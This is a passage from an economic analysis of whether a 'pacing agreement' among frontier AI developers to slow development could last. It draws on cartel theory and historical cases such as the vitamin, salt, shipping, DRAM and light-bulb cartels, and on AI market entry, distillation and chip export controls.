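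A company that overpays for vitamins can pass on the cost, and may not mind as long as its competitors pay even more. But a company or government that wants a more capable AI model than its rivals have can't get that from a discount, and might offer one developer a very large contract to supply it. Frontier AI scores "unclear" on large buyers because the cartel evidence is divided and concerns buyers who wanted a lower price.

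### Members that cannot wait

The theory of repeated games predicts most clearly that agreements are harder to sustain when firms are impatient, and the least patient firms are those that need cash soon or may go bankrupt. Fershtman and Pakes (2000) add that the stronger members may not want to save such a firm and can start a price war to push it out of the market sooner.

To measure this pressure, Levenstein and Suslow used interest coverage, a standard test of whether a company can service its debts:

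(operating profit − non-operating expense + depreciation) / interest expense

A company with 50 million dollars of operating profit, 10 million of non-operating expense, 20 million of depreciation and 80 million of interest to pay has a coverage of 0.75, which means its income doesn't cover its interest. For each cartel in each year, the researchers used the figure for the weakest member, reasoning that an agreement fails as soon as one firm has more to gain by cheating than by complying.

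When the weakest member's coverage was below 1, the hazard of natural death was 3.41 times as high. The average risk of natural death in the whole sample was 4.9 per cent a year, and 3.41 times that is about 17 per cent. At that rate, 69 per cent of cartels would survive two years, compared with 90 per cent at the average rate.

The estimate is statistically significant but very imprecise, because only about 4 per cent of the 499 cartel-years had a member in this position. There is still some reason to trust it, since it agrees with the theory and Busse (2002) had already linked airlines' financial condition to price wars.

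Market interest rates should matter in the same way, because they affect how every firm values the future. The two studies seem to disagree about their effect.

| Condition | Sample | Hazard ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member can't cover its interest | International cartels, natural death | 3.41 | 1.2 to 9.9 |
| Short-term US interest rate, one point higher | International cartels, natural death | 0.96 | 0.70 to 1.32 |
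| Real long-term US interest rate, one point higher | US cartels, any ending | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.15 |
| Debt relative to assets in the industry, one unit higher | US cartels, any ending | 1.59 | 0.76 to 3.32 |

(The intervals for the international cartels are calculated from the published test statistics.)

The American result comes from 1,392 cartel-years between the 1950s and 2011. Levenstein and Suslow measured the real interest rate as the yield on ten-year government bonds minus the previous year's inflation. Each additional percentage point multiplies the hazard of breakup by 1.08, so a rate four points higher raises the hazard by 36 per cent.

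The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the interval for the international cartels easily contains 1.08, so those data can't distinguish the American effect from no effect. The American sample also covers a longer period in which interest rates varied more, but it doesn't record why each cartel ended. Prosecutors went after many local cartels in the 1970s and 1980s, so some of the apparent effect of interest rates could be due to the timing of prosecutions.

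The American study found no significant effect of financial distress, but most of the cartel members were private, so it used figures for listed companies in the same industry. Those figures can miss a member that is close to bankruptcy in a healthy industry, and the international study suggests that a single member's distress is what matters.

Financial distress is also more likely to break an agreement than a rise in interest rates is. A rise in rates from 4 to 8 per cent lowers *d* from 0.96 to 0.93, still well above the threshold for five or even eight firms. But a company that expects to run out of money next year may behave as if its *d* were close to zero.

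Frequent changes in firms' patience also weaken agreements. *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that the prices and profits firms can sustain fall as the discount factor, the weight they put on future profits, becomes more volatile, even if its average stays the same. A firm that is patient this year may know that its rival won't be next year, which makes the agreement worth less today.

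### Revenue that outruns the forecasts

AI revenue has grown quickly and has been hard to predict. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts reported that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached 100 billion dollars by July, while skilled forecasters had expected 90 billion by the end of the year.

Frontier AI scores "unclear" on growth. In the formula, growth helps an agreement last only while developers expect the growth to continue, and revenue can't keep rising at this pace for long. The few studies of cartel duration suggest that fast growth shortens agreements, and the industry is growing far faster than the roughly 4 to 7 per cent a year at which British cartels were most common. The effect of growth also depends largely on whether today's developers expect to keep it for themselves.

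Frontier AI development scores "unfavourable" on predictability. Suslow's results suggest that even pleasant surprises shorten agreements, and developers would struggle to negotiate limits based on forecasts that go out of date within months. A company that accepted a limit when it expected 20 billion dollars in sales may want to renegotiate when it sees a chance of 60 billion.

Outside inspection would remove part of this problem. In Green and Porter's model, a fall in demand disrupts collusion only because firms have to guess its cause. Suppose a developer loses a tenth of its customers in a month. If evaluators can confirm that no rival has trained a forbidden model, the developer can attribute the loss to marketing or taste and stay in the agreement. But members' interests also change when the market does, and evaluators can't prevent that.

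Limited capacity may matter more in AI than it did in British manufacturing. Developers need computing power both to train models and to serve customers. If one developer breaks the agreement while every data centre is full, the others can't retaliate at once by offering more to its customers or starting large training runs, unless they cut back elsewhere. A chip shortage would also slow the developer that cheats, but it can plan for the shortage.

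### Who could afford to keep a pacing agreement?

The possible members of a pacing agreement have very different finances. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their large advertising businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic grew by raising money from investors and have to keep persuading investors to fund them.

Interest coverage is a poor measure of financial pressure on a developer that spends more than it earns but has borrowed little, because it may owe hardly any interest. For example, a developer that takes in 20 billion dollars a year, spends 30 billion and has 15 billion in the bank would have 18 months to raise more money or cut its costs, even without a debt problem. Whether it can wait for the rewards of an agreement depends on what its investors think of the agreement.

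The risk of running out of money weakens a member's incentive to keep to an agreement in the same way as the risk of a false alarm. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, a member of a three-firm agreement can face a yearly chance of failure of up to 27 per cent and still gain by keeping to it. The limit falls to 12 per cent in a group of five and 4 per cent in a group of eight. An agreement with more developers therefore needs its members to be in better financial health, but each new member raises the chance that one of them is not.

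A price cartel helps its financially weak members because it raises prices straight away, and the extra cash can cover an interest payment. A pacing agreement brings in no such cash, and it may delay the product that investors were paying for. But it can reduce costs, since a developer that postpones a training run doesn't have to pay for it yet.

How much a developer saves by pausing training depends on what it has already promised to buy. Contracts for chips, electricity and data-centre space can run for years and, like debt, must be paid whether or not the company is training a new model. A developer with more customers than it can serve could use the idle capacity for them and lose little by waiting. But a developer that had ordered computers for a model it was no longer allowed to train would be under heavy pressure to defect.

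Selling shares to the public could make a developer more or less patient. In November 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files before such a sale in the United States. New money from shareholders would let a company wait longer. Rivals would also see its spending in regular public accounts, which would make a large training programme harder to hide.

Agreements are at more risk in the months before a share sale, because the price depends on what investors believe during a few weeks, and an impressive new model is worth more then than at other times. Suppose three equal firms have a joint profit of 100 a year, and each could normally earn 100 by defecting and nothing afterwards. Their threshold is 0.67, but it rises to 0.78 if a well-timed breach would bring in 150 by also raising the share price. Members could reduce this temptation by settling the terms before any of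 them sells shares, and by requiring each company to describe those terms to investors. A company that then broke the agreement would have to explain itself to its shareholders as well as its rivals.

Frontier AI scores "unclear" on financial pressure. There is fairly good evidence that one financially distressed member endangers an agreement, but whether a pacing agreement would include such a member depends on who joined and what they had already promised to pay for. An agreement between Google and one well-funded rival could pass this test easily. An agreement that included every developer within a year of the frontier would last only as long as the company with the least money left could afford to comply.

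## Can outsiders undo an agreement, and who could enter frontier AI?

When a cartel restricts output, firms outside it benefit because they can charge the cartel's high price, or slightly less, without cutting their own output. In the older studies of international cartels, entry and substitute products ended between 15 and 41 per cent of agreements. A pacing agreement would instead give outsiders time to catch up while the members hold back. Once an outsider is ahead, the members have little reason to keep holding back.

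### Why success attracts entrants

The incentive constraint can be extended to cover entry. Suppose that entering the market costs *F*, that the cartel admits every newcomer, and that its members split the joint profit Π equally. One of *n* members then earns a stream of profit worth (Π/*n*)/(1 − *d*). Firms keep entering as long as this is more than *F*, so entry stops at

*n* = Π / (*F*(1 − *d*))

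The constraint *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, rearranged, allows at most 1/(1 − *d*) members. Entry therefore stops in time only if

*F* ≥ Π

For a cartel to survive, entering the market must cost at least as much as the whole cartel earns in one period. Suppose the members jointly earn 100 million dollars a year and *d* is 0.9, so the cartel can hold together with up to ten members. If a new plant costs 125 million, firms enter until there are eight, and the cartel survives. If a plant costs 80 million, there is room for twelve firms, and the cartel fails.

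Market size cancels out of the basic constraint, but it affects entry. A larger market offers more profit while a plant costs the same, so it attracts more firms. A newcomer that expects the agreement to collapse might stay out, but the prospect won't deter a firm whose costs are low enough to make money at competitive prices.

Levenstein and Suslow note in their survey that the risk of entry grows as a cartel ages, since outsiders need time to respond. They also cite Baker (1995), who argued that established firms adopt innovations more slowly than newcomers, so a cartel attracts entrants by neglecting better methods as well as by charging more. Firms in a pacing agreement would neglect better methods deliberately.

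The convicted cartels don't clearly show the effect of age. Levenstein and Suslow report that the seven that ended mainly because outsiders grew had lasted 6.4 years on average, compared with 7.7 years for the six that ended through cheating. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Vitamin B6

In January 1991, senior executives of the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche went to Tokyo to reach an agreement on vitamin B6 with two Japanese producers, Takeda and Daiichi. The vitamin's price had fallen by 15 to 20 per cent during 1989 and 1990. According to the European Commission's decision on the vitamin cartels, the three companies set their quotas by subtracting Chinese producers' sales from the total world market and dividing the rest in proportion to their own 1990 sales. Chinese producers had about 3 per cent of the market in 1991, so subtracting their sales made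 little difference to the quotas.

The European price of vitamin B6 rose from 51 marks a kilogram in early 1991 to almost 80 a year later, partly because of collusion and partly because of a shortage. BASF and Merck had stopped selling the vitamin, and Daiichi had closed its old plant seven months before its new one opened. At a meeting in April 1992, Roche and Takeda attributed the "dramatic" rise to the shortage and concluded that they could keep raising the price. They planned a list price of 95 marks from July.

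By 1993, Chinese producers had 48 per cent of the world market. The share left for the cartel had shrunk from 97 per cent to 52 per cent, which would be a loss of nearly half its sales if total sales stayed the same.

The members then began to compete with one another on price. Roche and Takeda had already failed to agree on quotas for 1993, because Roche wanted Takeda to stop expanding. Daiichi began to sell below their prices, and they decided to match Daiichi but not the Chinese. Roche wanted all three companies to meet, but the Japanese producers would meet only one competitor at a time. In July 1994, Roche cut its price by 28 per cent to match Chinese prices. Its lowest list price was now 53 marks, about the market price when the cartel began. By then the members had given up the agreement.

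A second vitamin cartel helps separate the effect of entry from that of poor organisation. Roche and Daiichi also colluded with BASF on vitamin B5, starting in the same month as the B6 cartel and using similar quotas. The B5 cartel lasted until February 1999, when its members learned that American prosecutors were about to act. It had competitors in Japan, Poland and Romania, but the Commission recorded no surge in their sales like the one in Chinese B6. The comparison is imperfect because the two cartels didn't have exactly the same members, but the B6 collapse is hard to blame on the way Roche ran its cartels.

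Chinese output of B6 responded to the cartel's own price, but the cartel subtracted that output as if it were fixed when it set its quotas. AI developers would make the same mistake if they measured their lead over outsiders only once at the start and planned several years of restraint around it.

### Salt

Salt makers in the Kanawha Valley, in what is now West Virginia, formed the earliest known American output cartel in November 1817. Stealey's *Kanawha Salt Company* recounts that they had expanded too much during the boom around the War of 1812, and prices had fallen below their costs. The largest producers first tried buying up failing competitors, but had only enough capital to control about half of the valley's output. They and 16 others then agreed to cap production at 450,000 bushels, give each member a quota and sell the salt centrally, but at least five producers never joined.

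The agreement was meant to last five years but soon collapsed. Stealey blames the Panic of 1819, a financial crisis that sharply reduced trade across the American West, so this failure is weak evidence about entry. The later failures are better evidence. Levenstein (1995), in *Mass Production Conquers the Pool*, counts at least 14 such agreements between 1817 and 1898. According to Levenstein and Suslow's survey, each lasted a year or two at most, although some state governments tried to help them.

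Members of a salt cartel could agree on how much to produce, but they couldn't stop outsiders from producing more. High transport costs once protected each salt-producing region's market, until steamboats, canals and railways removed that protection. New York's output more than doubled between 1816 and 1825, during construction of the Erie Canal, and new producers later appeared in Ohio, Michigan, Kansas and Utah. Between 1882 and 1905, American output rose from 6.4 million to 26 million barrels a year, and the average price fell from 67 cents a barrel to 23.

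Collusion worked much better in bromine than in salt, though many of the same firms extracted both from the same brine. National distributors sold the whole bromine cartel's output. A new producer couldn't easily copy their sales networks, technical staff and reputations, so it had to sell through them, and they could insist that it cooperate with the cartel. Salt wasn't profitable enough to support such distributors.

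Even this barrier was temporary. Dow Chemical entered with a new mass-production process that at first worked badly. It joined the established sales arrangements and used the high prices to pay for improving the process and building its own sales operation. Once it no longer needed the distributors, it broke with the cartel. Similarly, a weaker AI developer could join a pacing agreement, improve its methods while the agreement slowed its rivals, and leave when it was ready to compete.

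### Shipping lines and the long purse

British shipping lines formed cartels, called conferences, to fix freight rates and sailing schedules on particular routes. Scott Morton (1996), in *Entry and Predation*, studied 47 cases between 1879 and 1929 in which an outside line entered a route that one of three conferences controlled. The routes ran from Britain to South Africa, India and the Far East. No antitrust law stopped the conferences from fighting newcomers, and their letters show that they meant to. Members of one wrote of "punishing" a line called Strick, for which they thought there was "no room" in the trade.

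Even without a fight, the conferences made entry costly by using a deferred rebate. A customer could usually get back 10 per cent of six months' freight charges, but only after using conference ships exclusively for those six months and for a further six to nine. A merchant who spent 1,000 pounds a month could lose about 1,200 pounds in rebates, or a tenth of a year's freight, by switching to a newcomer. To win a single month of that merchant's cargo, the newcomer would have had to carry it free and pay the merchant about 200 pounds as well.

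A typical price war lasted three months and halved freight rates to the ports the newcomer served. Scott Morton tested several explanations of why conferences fought some newcomers and not others. The best supported was the "long purse" theory, in which a firm starts a price war because it expects its rival to run out of money first. Newcomers less than five years old were the most likely to face a price war. Conferences were less likely to fight large shipping lines, and less likely to fight anyone when trade was growing fast.

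The conferences fought only 14 of the 47 newcomers and drove out six of them. Another four left without a price war, after agreeing with the conference to stay out of each other's territory. The other 37 stayed. The conferences lasted throughout the period mainly because they admitted the newcomers they couldn't cheaply defeat. (The study can't count lines that never tried to enter, and its statistical results rest on few cases, many of them significant only at the 10 per cent level.)

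The conference for cargo from Singapore was far less stable, because merchants could instead hire the many ships that passed through with empty space on their way back to Europe. Fighting newcomers or buying them off is of little use when more ships keep arriving.

AI developers could fight a price war without breaking a pacing agreement, since the agreement would limit what they build, not what they charge. Google could cover its losses with advertising profits. Low prices could deprive a young laboratory of revenue, though predatory pricing is now illegal in many countries. Low prices would do less harm to a developer whose government or parent company was willing to cover its losses.

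### Barriers that cartels find, and barriers they build

If easy entry breaks cartels, they should be more common in industries that are hard to enter. Symeonidis found that collusion in Britain was more common in capital-intensive industries, which fits this because expensive plant is a sunk cost, which a firm can't recover if it leaves. Most of the British cartels placed no significant restrictions on entry, so the cost of the plant was probably enough to protect them. Dick found the same pattern among American export cartels, but Hay and Kelley found no link between fixed costs and collusion in American prosecutions. None of these results measures how long a cartel lasts.

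Other cartels build their own barriers. Levenstein and Suslow found that 36 per cent of the 81 convicted international cartels had deliberately tried to keep rivals out or remove them. Graphite electrode producers restricted access to their technology. Members of an electrical carbon cartel refused to supply graphite to an East German competitor and undercut its prices with every customer. Organic peroxide producers agreed on which competitors each would buy.

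Cartels that tried to exclude outsiders were somewhat less likely to break up, but the effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The comparison may understate how well exclusion works, since a cartel has no reason to attack outsiders unless they already threaten it. Exclusion can also backfire. Powerpipe, a small pipe maker, complained to the European Commission that a cartel had lured away its key managers and interfered with its contracts, which led to the investigation that ended the cartel.

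Governments can build stronger barriers than firms can. The potash cartel obtained export tariffs, and citric acid producers obtained protection against cheap imports. Export controls on AI chips may similarly protect a pacing agreement from outsiders, although the United States did not introduce them for that purpose.

### Selling AI is easier than reaching the frontier

A company can enter the AI business without training a model. It can download an open-weight model, rent computers to run it and charge customers for the service. If today's leading developers formed a cartel to raise prices, such companies would be a serious threat to it.

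Outsiders that sell existing models are a much smaller threat to a pacing agreement, because those sales do not advance the frontier. They can still weaken the agreement by taking revenue from its members, since a member short of money has more reason to defect. The customers that Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied mostly stayed with closed models, but that might change under a pacing agreement, which would give cheap open-weight models time to catch up with the members' best ones.

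An outsider directly defeats the agreement only if it matches or passes the members' capabilities. It could be a new laboratory or an existing developer that was a few months behind when the agreement began.

### What a new laboratory needs

The final training run is a smaller obstacle to entry than it sounds. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would take about 28 million chip-hours if each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. That would cost about 83 million dollars at an assumed rental price of three dollars per chip-hour. Rented chips are also less of a sunk cost than a steel mill, since a laboratory that fails can stop renting them.

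Finding out what to train costs far more than the final training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training of released models. A newcomer can skip some, but not all, of those experiments by reading published work or hiring people who ran them.

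Investors have funded attempts to enter frontier AI. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about 2 billion dollars in July 2025, according to Reuters. AMI Labs, AI pioneer Yann LeCun's new company, raised about 1 billion in March 2026, according to TechCrunch. These sums would cover several training runs of the size above, but not years of research on OpenAI's scale.

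New laboratories also have difficulty keeping skilled people. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that two of Thinking Machines Lab's co-founders were leaving for OpenAI. Any large developer can hire away a new laboratory's staff by offering better pay and more computing power, without conspiring with others as the pipe cartel allegedly did against Powerpipe.

Electricity and chips are scarce too, which favours companies that have already signed contracts for them. The International Energy Agency sees delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on the growth of data centres (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026).

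A newcomer with enough money can overcome all of this quickly. Elon Musk announced xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, in July 2023. Its Grok 3 model, released in February 2025, immediately took first place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. If the frontier stopped advancing, a similarly rich newcomer could plausibly reach it within two years.

The barriers would also fall over the life of a pacing agreement. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) measures the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. If that growth continued for three years, the computing power sold each quarter would be 16 times as large. A training run that needed 1 per cent of a quarter's new computing power at the start would need about 0.06 per cent at the end. Even if members kept their ceiling unchanged, more and more outsiders could get enough chips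 to reach it.

### Followers a few months behind

Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, so Chinese developers wouldn't have to start from nothing. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, writes that Amodei's plan would bring in authoritarian countries last, so Chinese developers might be outside the agreement for some time.

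How much time the members have depends on how fast each side moves. If the outsider is faster, it catches up after

lag / (outsider's pace − members' pace)

where a pace of 1 is the frontier's speed before the agreement. With a lag of seven months, the results are as follows.

| Members' pace | Outsider at full pace | Outsider at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 7 months | 14 months |
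| Half pace | 14 months | Never |
| Three-quarters pace | 28 months | Never |

A follower's pace depends partly on the leaders, because it learns from them. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek reported in its January 2025 paper on R1 that a smaller model trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

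DeepSeek copied from its own model in that experiment, but developers can also copy from a competitor's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, since it needs a stronger model to copy. DeepSeek's researchers thought that going beyond existing capabilities might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If the members of a pacing agreement stopped releasing better models, followers would soon have nothing new to copy and would probably slow down as they approached the frontier. The catch-up times in the table may therefore be too short, though a follower can alarm the members without overtaking them.

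Open-weight models also help followers, because each developer can build on what the others publish. If one developer publishes a strong model during a pause, every outsider gets a better starting point, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

### Chip controls as a barrier

Chinese companies had been getting round American limits on chip exports by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). If Moonshot loses access to such data centres entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation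 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

If halving Moonshot's release rate also halved its rate of progress, Moonshot would move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. Members that paused completely would keep their lead for 14 months instead of seven, and members that only halved their pace would keep it indefinitely. But Moonshot might make each release a bigger improvement, and other Chinese developers may have more chips of their own. The forecast also assumes a total loss of access, while the rule requires a licence that the government could grant. Distillation gets round part of the barrier too, because it needs much less computing power than discovering the same abilities independently.

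This kind of barrier may weaken over time for the same reason a cartel's high price does. The longer Chinese developers go without American chips, the more Chinese manufacturers stand to gain from making replacements.

Frontier AI scores "unfavourable" on entry into selling AI, but this would matter far more to a price cartel than to a pacing agreement. It also scores "unfavourable" on entry at the frontier if the agreement is a complete pause that lasts more than about a year and leaves out Chinese developers, because a follower would catch up in 14 months even at half its usual pace. The score is "unclear" for a partial slowdown, because the outcome depends on chip controls that are only weeks old and on how fast followers can move without a leader to copy.

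The shipping conferences lasted by admitting newcomers that were too strong to drive out. The United States could similarly offer chip licences to Chinese developers that accepted the same limits and inspections as everyone else. The offer would be worth most while those developers still needed American chips. However, a developer could use the chips to improve its methods and then leave the agreement, which is the risk that bromine producers took with Dow.

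## Does rapid innovation break agreements, and have firms ever agreed to slow it?

Economists usually list fast innovation among the conditions that break cartels, because a member can undo an agreement by inventing something the others can't match. Few industries have changed as fast as frontier AI. But this reasoning may not fully apply to an agreement to slow AI development, which tries to limit the innovation that a price cartel only has to survive.

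### What a breakthrough does to the incentive constraint

Ivaldi and colleagues give two reasons why innovation makes collusion harder. If an innovation may soon let one firm drive the others out of the market, each firm has less future profit to protect. The firms left behind also lose their power to punish the innovator, since cutting the price of an outdated product does little harm to a rival with a far better one.

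Let *h* be the chance in each period that some firm makes a breakthrough that ends the shared profit, and let *W* be what the breakthrough is worth to the firm that makes it. If *n* firms are equally likely to succeed, a firm that keeps the agreement expects

*V* = Π/*n* + *d* × [(*h*/*n*)*W* + (1 − *h*)*V*]

The first term is this period's share of the profit. The bracket covers next period, when the firm either makes the breakthrough itself, loses out to a rival that does, or carries on as before. Solving for *V* gives

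*V* = (Π/*n* + *dhW*/*n*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*))

A firm that undercuts the others earns Π now and nothing from later sales, but it keeps its chance of making the breakthrough. It expects

Π + (*dhW*/*n*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*))

The terms containing *W* are identical and cancel. Keeping the agreement pays at least as well as cheating if

*d*(1 − *h*) ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The risk of a breakthrough therefore weakens an agreement in the same way as the risk of a false alarm. With five firms and a *d* of 0.9, the agreement can survive a yearly breakthrough risk of up to about 11 per cent. The same formula applies if an outsider makes the breakthrough and drives out every member.

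*h* counts only advances large enough to end the shared profit, so an industry whose firms keep up with one another can improve its products every month and still have an *h* close to zero.

A pacing agreement can also lower *h*, the yearly chance of a breakthrough. Suppose five firms with a *d* of 0.9 face a 20 per cent chance when they all race. A price cartel among them would fail, because 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72 and they need 0.8. If a pacing agreement halved the chance to 10 per cent, the product would rise to 0.81 and the agreement would hold. Each member therefore finds it easier to hold back when all the others do, but if they begin to doubt one another, they will expect more breakthroughs and have less reason to hold back.

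### Technology in the cartel record

According to Levenstein and Suslow, technological change was decisive in ending four of Griffin's 54 international cartels, those in rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate. (Their table of causes gives 9.3 per cent, which would be five.) Chile, for example, dominated the supply of natural nitrate, used in fertiliser and explosives, until chemists learned to make nitrogen compounds from air.

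Four in 54 probably understates how often innovation breaks cartels. Substitutes helped to end another 9 per cent of Griffin's cartels, and some of those substitutes were presumably inventions. When a newcomer breaks a cartel with a better process, as Dow did in bromine, a researcher may record the cause as entry. Firms that expect an upheaval may also never form a cartel, and so never appear in the data. But cartels can survive a good deal of technological change, as the oil cartel did in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies.

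Studies of cartel duration can't settle whether rapid innovation breaks agreements, because they seldom measure innovation. None of the explanatory variables that Levenstein and Suslow describe for their 81 convicted cartels measures it. The next best evidence is on where cartels form.

Symeonidis studied British industries in the 1950s, counting an industry as research-intensive if it spent more than 1 per cent of sales on research and development. Of the 32 research-intensive industries, 12 had cartels (38 per cent), compared with 59 of the other 119 (50 per cent). After controls for other industry characteristics, the difference was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and in a few, research-intensive industries were more likely to have cartels. Heavy advertising had a much clearer effect, reducing the probability of collusion by 25 to 35 per cent.

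Symeonidis suggests that a firm with a clearly inferior product may be unable to survive in some research-intensive industries. The remaining firms are then fairly similar, which makes it easier for them to agree. Heavy electrical machinery may be an example, since only a few British firms could make it and they colluded on price. Something similar may be true of frontier AI, since a developer that falls behind is no longer at the frontier. But a threshold of 1 per cent of sales is very low by AI standards, so the British results are weak evidence about an industry that spends this heavily on research.

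American data fit the same pattern. Smyth (2019), in *An Experiment on Innovation and Collusion*, studied 50 price conspiracies that American authorities prosecuted between 1972 and 1982, and found that 37 were in industries with below-average research spending. The link between low research spending and collusion remained after Smyth controlled for profits, advertising, size and concentration, though its statistical significance was borderline.

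*Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation* (Kang, 2025) examined 461 American cartel cases and found that colluding firms filed 28 per cent more patents and spent 16 per cent more on research while the cartel lasted. Both figures fell back afterwards. Smyth, however, cites an earlier and much smaller study, which found that price conspiracies held back cost-saving innovation in gymnasium seating, rock salt and structural steel. If Kang is right, conspiracies aren't rarer in research-intensive industries because colluding firms do less research. Kang's result also suggests that a price cartel among AI developers could speed up AI development, by giving them more money for research and fewer other ways to compete.

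Smyth ran an experiment to test whether innovation itself hinders collusion. Students played in groups of four for 25 rounds. In each round, they could buy up to 20 attempts at inventing a new product, and then they set a price. A successful inventor had a separate market for that round, while the others, who could exchange messages, competed to sell one identical product.

Each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success in one version and 15 per cent in another, so a student who bought ten attempts would succeed 40 per cent of the time in the first and 80 per cent in the second. In theory, prices should have been the same in both, but they were significantly higher when innovation was unlikely. Smyth attributes this to practice at cooperating, because students who rarely invented anything spent more rounds selling side by side.

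The experiment is good evidence that innovation can weaken collusion even when an inventor's lead lasts only one round. It supports the formula less directly, because no invention drove a rival out permanently. Smyth's proposed mechanism may also be weak in AI, where the leading developers compete for many of the same customers however often they release new models.

### A cartel in memory chips

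Makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, formed a cartel in one of the fastest-moving industries of its time. The capacity of a DRAM chip had quadrupled roughly every three years for decades. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010), which announced the fines, names ten companies, including Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Micron, and dates the cartel from 1 July 1998 to 15 June 2002. The Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005) gives the same end date for the American conspiracy but a start date nine months later.

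The companies coordinated the prices they quoted to large computer makers such as Dell, IBM and Apple, mostly through contacts between two firms at a time. They also exchanged sales figures to check that everyone was charging the agreed prices. Customers who later sued alleged that, near the end, some of the companies set up a shared mailing list because emailing and calling one another had become too much trouble.

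The cartel lasted almost four years, about half the average for convicted international cartels, but neither authority blames technology for its end. American investigators subpoenaed Micron in June 2002, and Micron revealed the cartel to the European Commission that year in return for immunity.

Ten firms with a *d* of 0.9 could tolerate no risk of a breakthrough, so the formula suggests this cartel could not last. The likely explanation is that *h* was very low despite the rapid progress. Memory chips follow common technical standards, and a firm that improved its production mainly lowered its costs, which rivals could match by moving to the next generation themselves. The cartel also restricted only prices and left members free to improve their chips.

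### Agreements to hold back a technology

Most cartels do not coordinate research. Symeonidis found that British firms set their research spending independently in all but one or two of the industries studied, even where they fixed prices together. Some shared technical information or licensed their patents to every cartel member. Other cartels tried to control who had a technology rather than how fast it improved. Levenstein and Suslow report that steel beam makers were accused of restricting the flow of technical information to outsiders.

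The Phoebus cartel is the best-known exception. The world's main light-bulb makers, including Osram, Philips and foreign affiliates of General Electric, set it up in Geneva in December 1924. Besides dividing markets, they agreed that a standard household bulb should last 1,000 hours, although many at the time lasted 1,500 to 2,000. *The Great Lightbulb Conspiracy* (Krajewski, 2014) describes how factories sent samples to a Swiss laboratory and paid fines if their bulbs lasted too long. The average life of members' bulbs fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in 1933–34.

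Some members cheated by making bulbs for a higher voltage than customers' mains supplied, which made the bulbs last longer. The cartel's own statistics on voltages exposed the practice, and the head of Philips complained, but the agreement survived. Outsiders did more damage in the 1930s, when important patents expired and cheap Japanese bulbs and a Scandinavian cooperative took sales from the members. The members had planned to continue until 1955, but the Second World War ended the agreement after about 15 years. (Whether the 1,000-hour limit made bulbs worse is disputed. A British government inquiry defended it in 1951, because a longer-lasting bulb gives less light for the same electricity.)

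American car makers allegedly held back pollution controls for almost as long. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing the controls. They shared the relevant patents royalty-free, so a company that invented a better device would gain no advantage over the others. According to the complaint, they also agreed on when to introduce new devices.

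Firms outside the agreement exposed the delay. The car makers had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory for the 1966 models, and the car makers then fitted their own systems to those models. The companies settled the lawsuit in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, and promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls. Because the case never went to trial, no court established how firm the agreement had been.

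In a similar case, the European Commission found in July 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded on systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and reassured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. The collusion lasted a little over five years, from June 2009 to October 2014. Daimler revealed the cartel and escaped a fine, while the other two paid 875 million euros in total. The decision was the Commission's first in a cartel case based solely on a restriction of technical development. The Commission did not explain in its announcement why the collusion stopped when it did.

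These cases show that rivals can hold back a technology for years, but in the two car cases companies had unusually little temptation to cheat. Few buyers choose a car for its cleaner exhaust, so a company that broke the agreement would have paid for better equipment and won few extra customers. In the notation of the general constraint, *B* was hardly larger than *K*. Phoebus is the more useful precedent for AI because customers do pay for a more capable model, just as a longer-lasting bulb was a real selling point, and Phoebus members still kept most of their production within the limits.

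Even the Phoebus cartel limited bulb life, which its members already knew how to extend. A member that cheated could sell longer-lasting bulbs without getting any better at inventing the next one. An AI developer that cheats on a pacing agreement may gain both a better product to sell and a greater ability to develop the next one.

### How quickly is AI changing?

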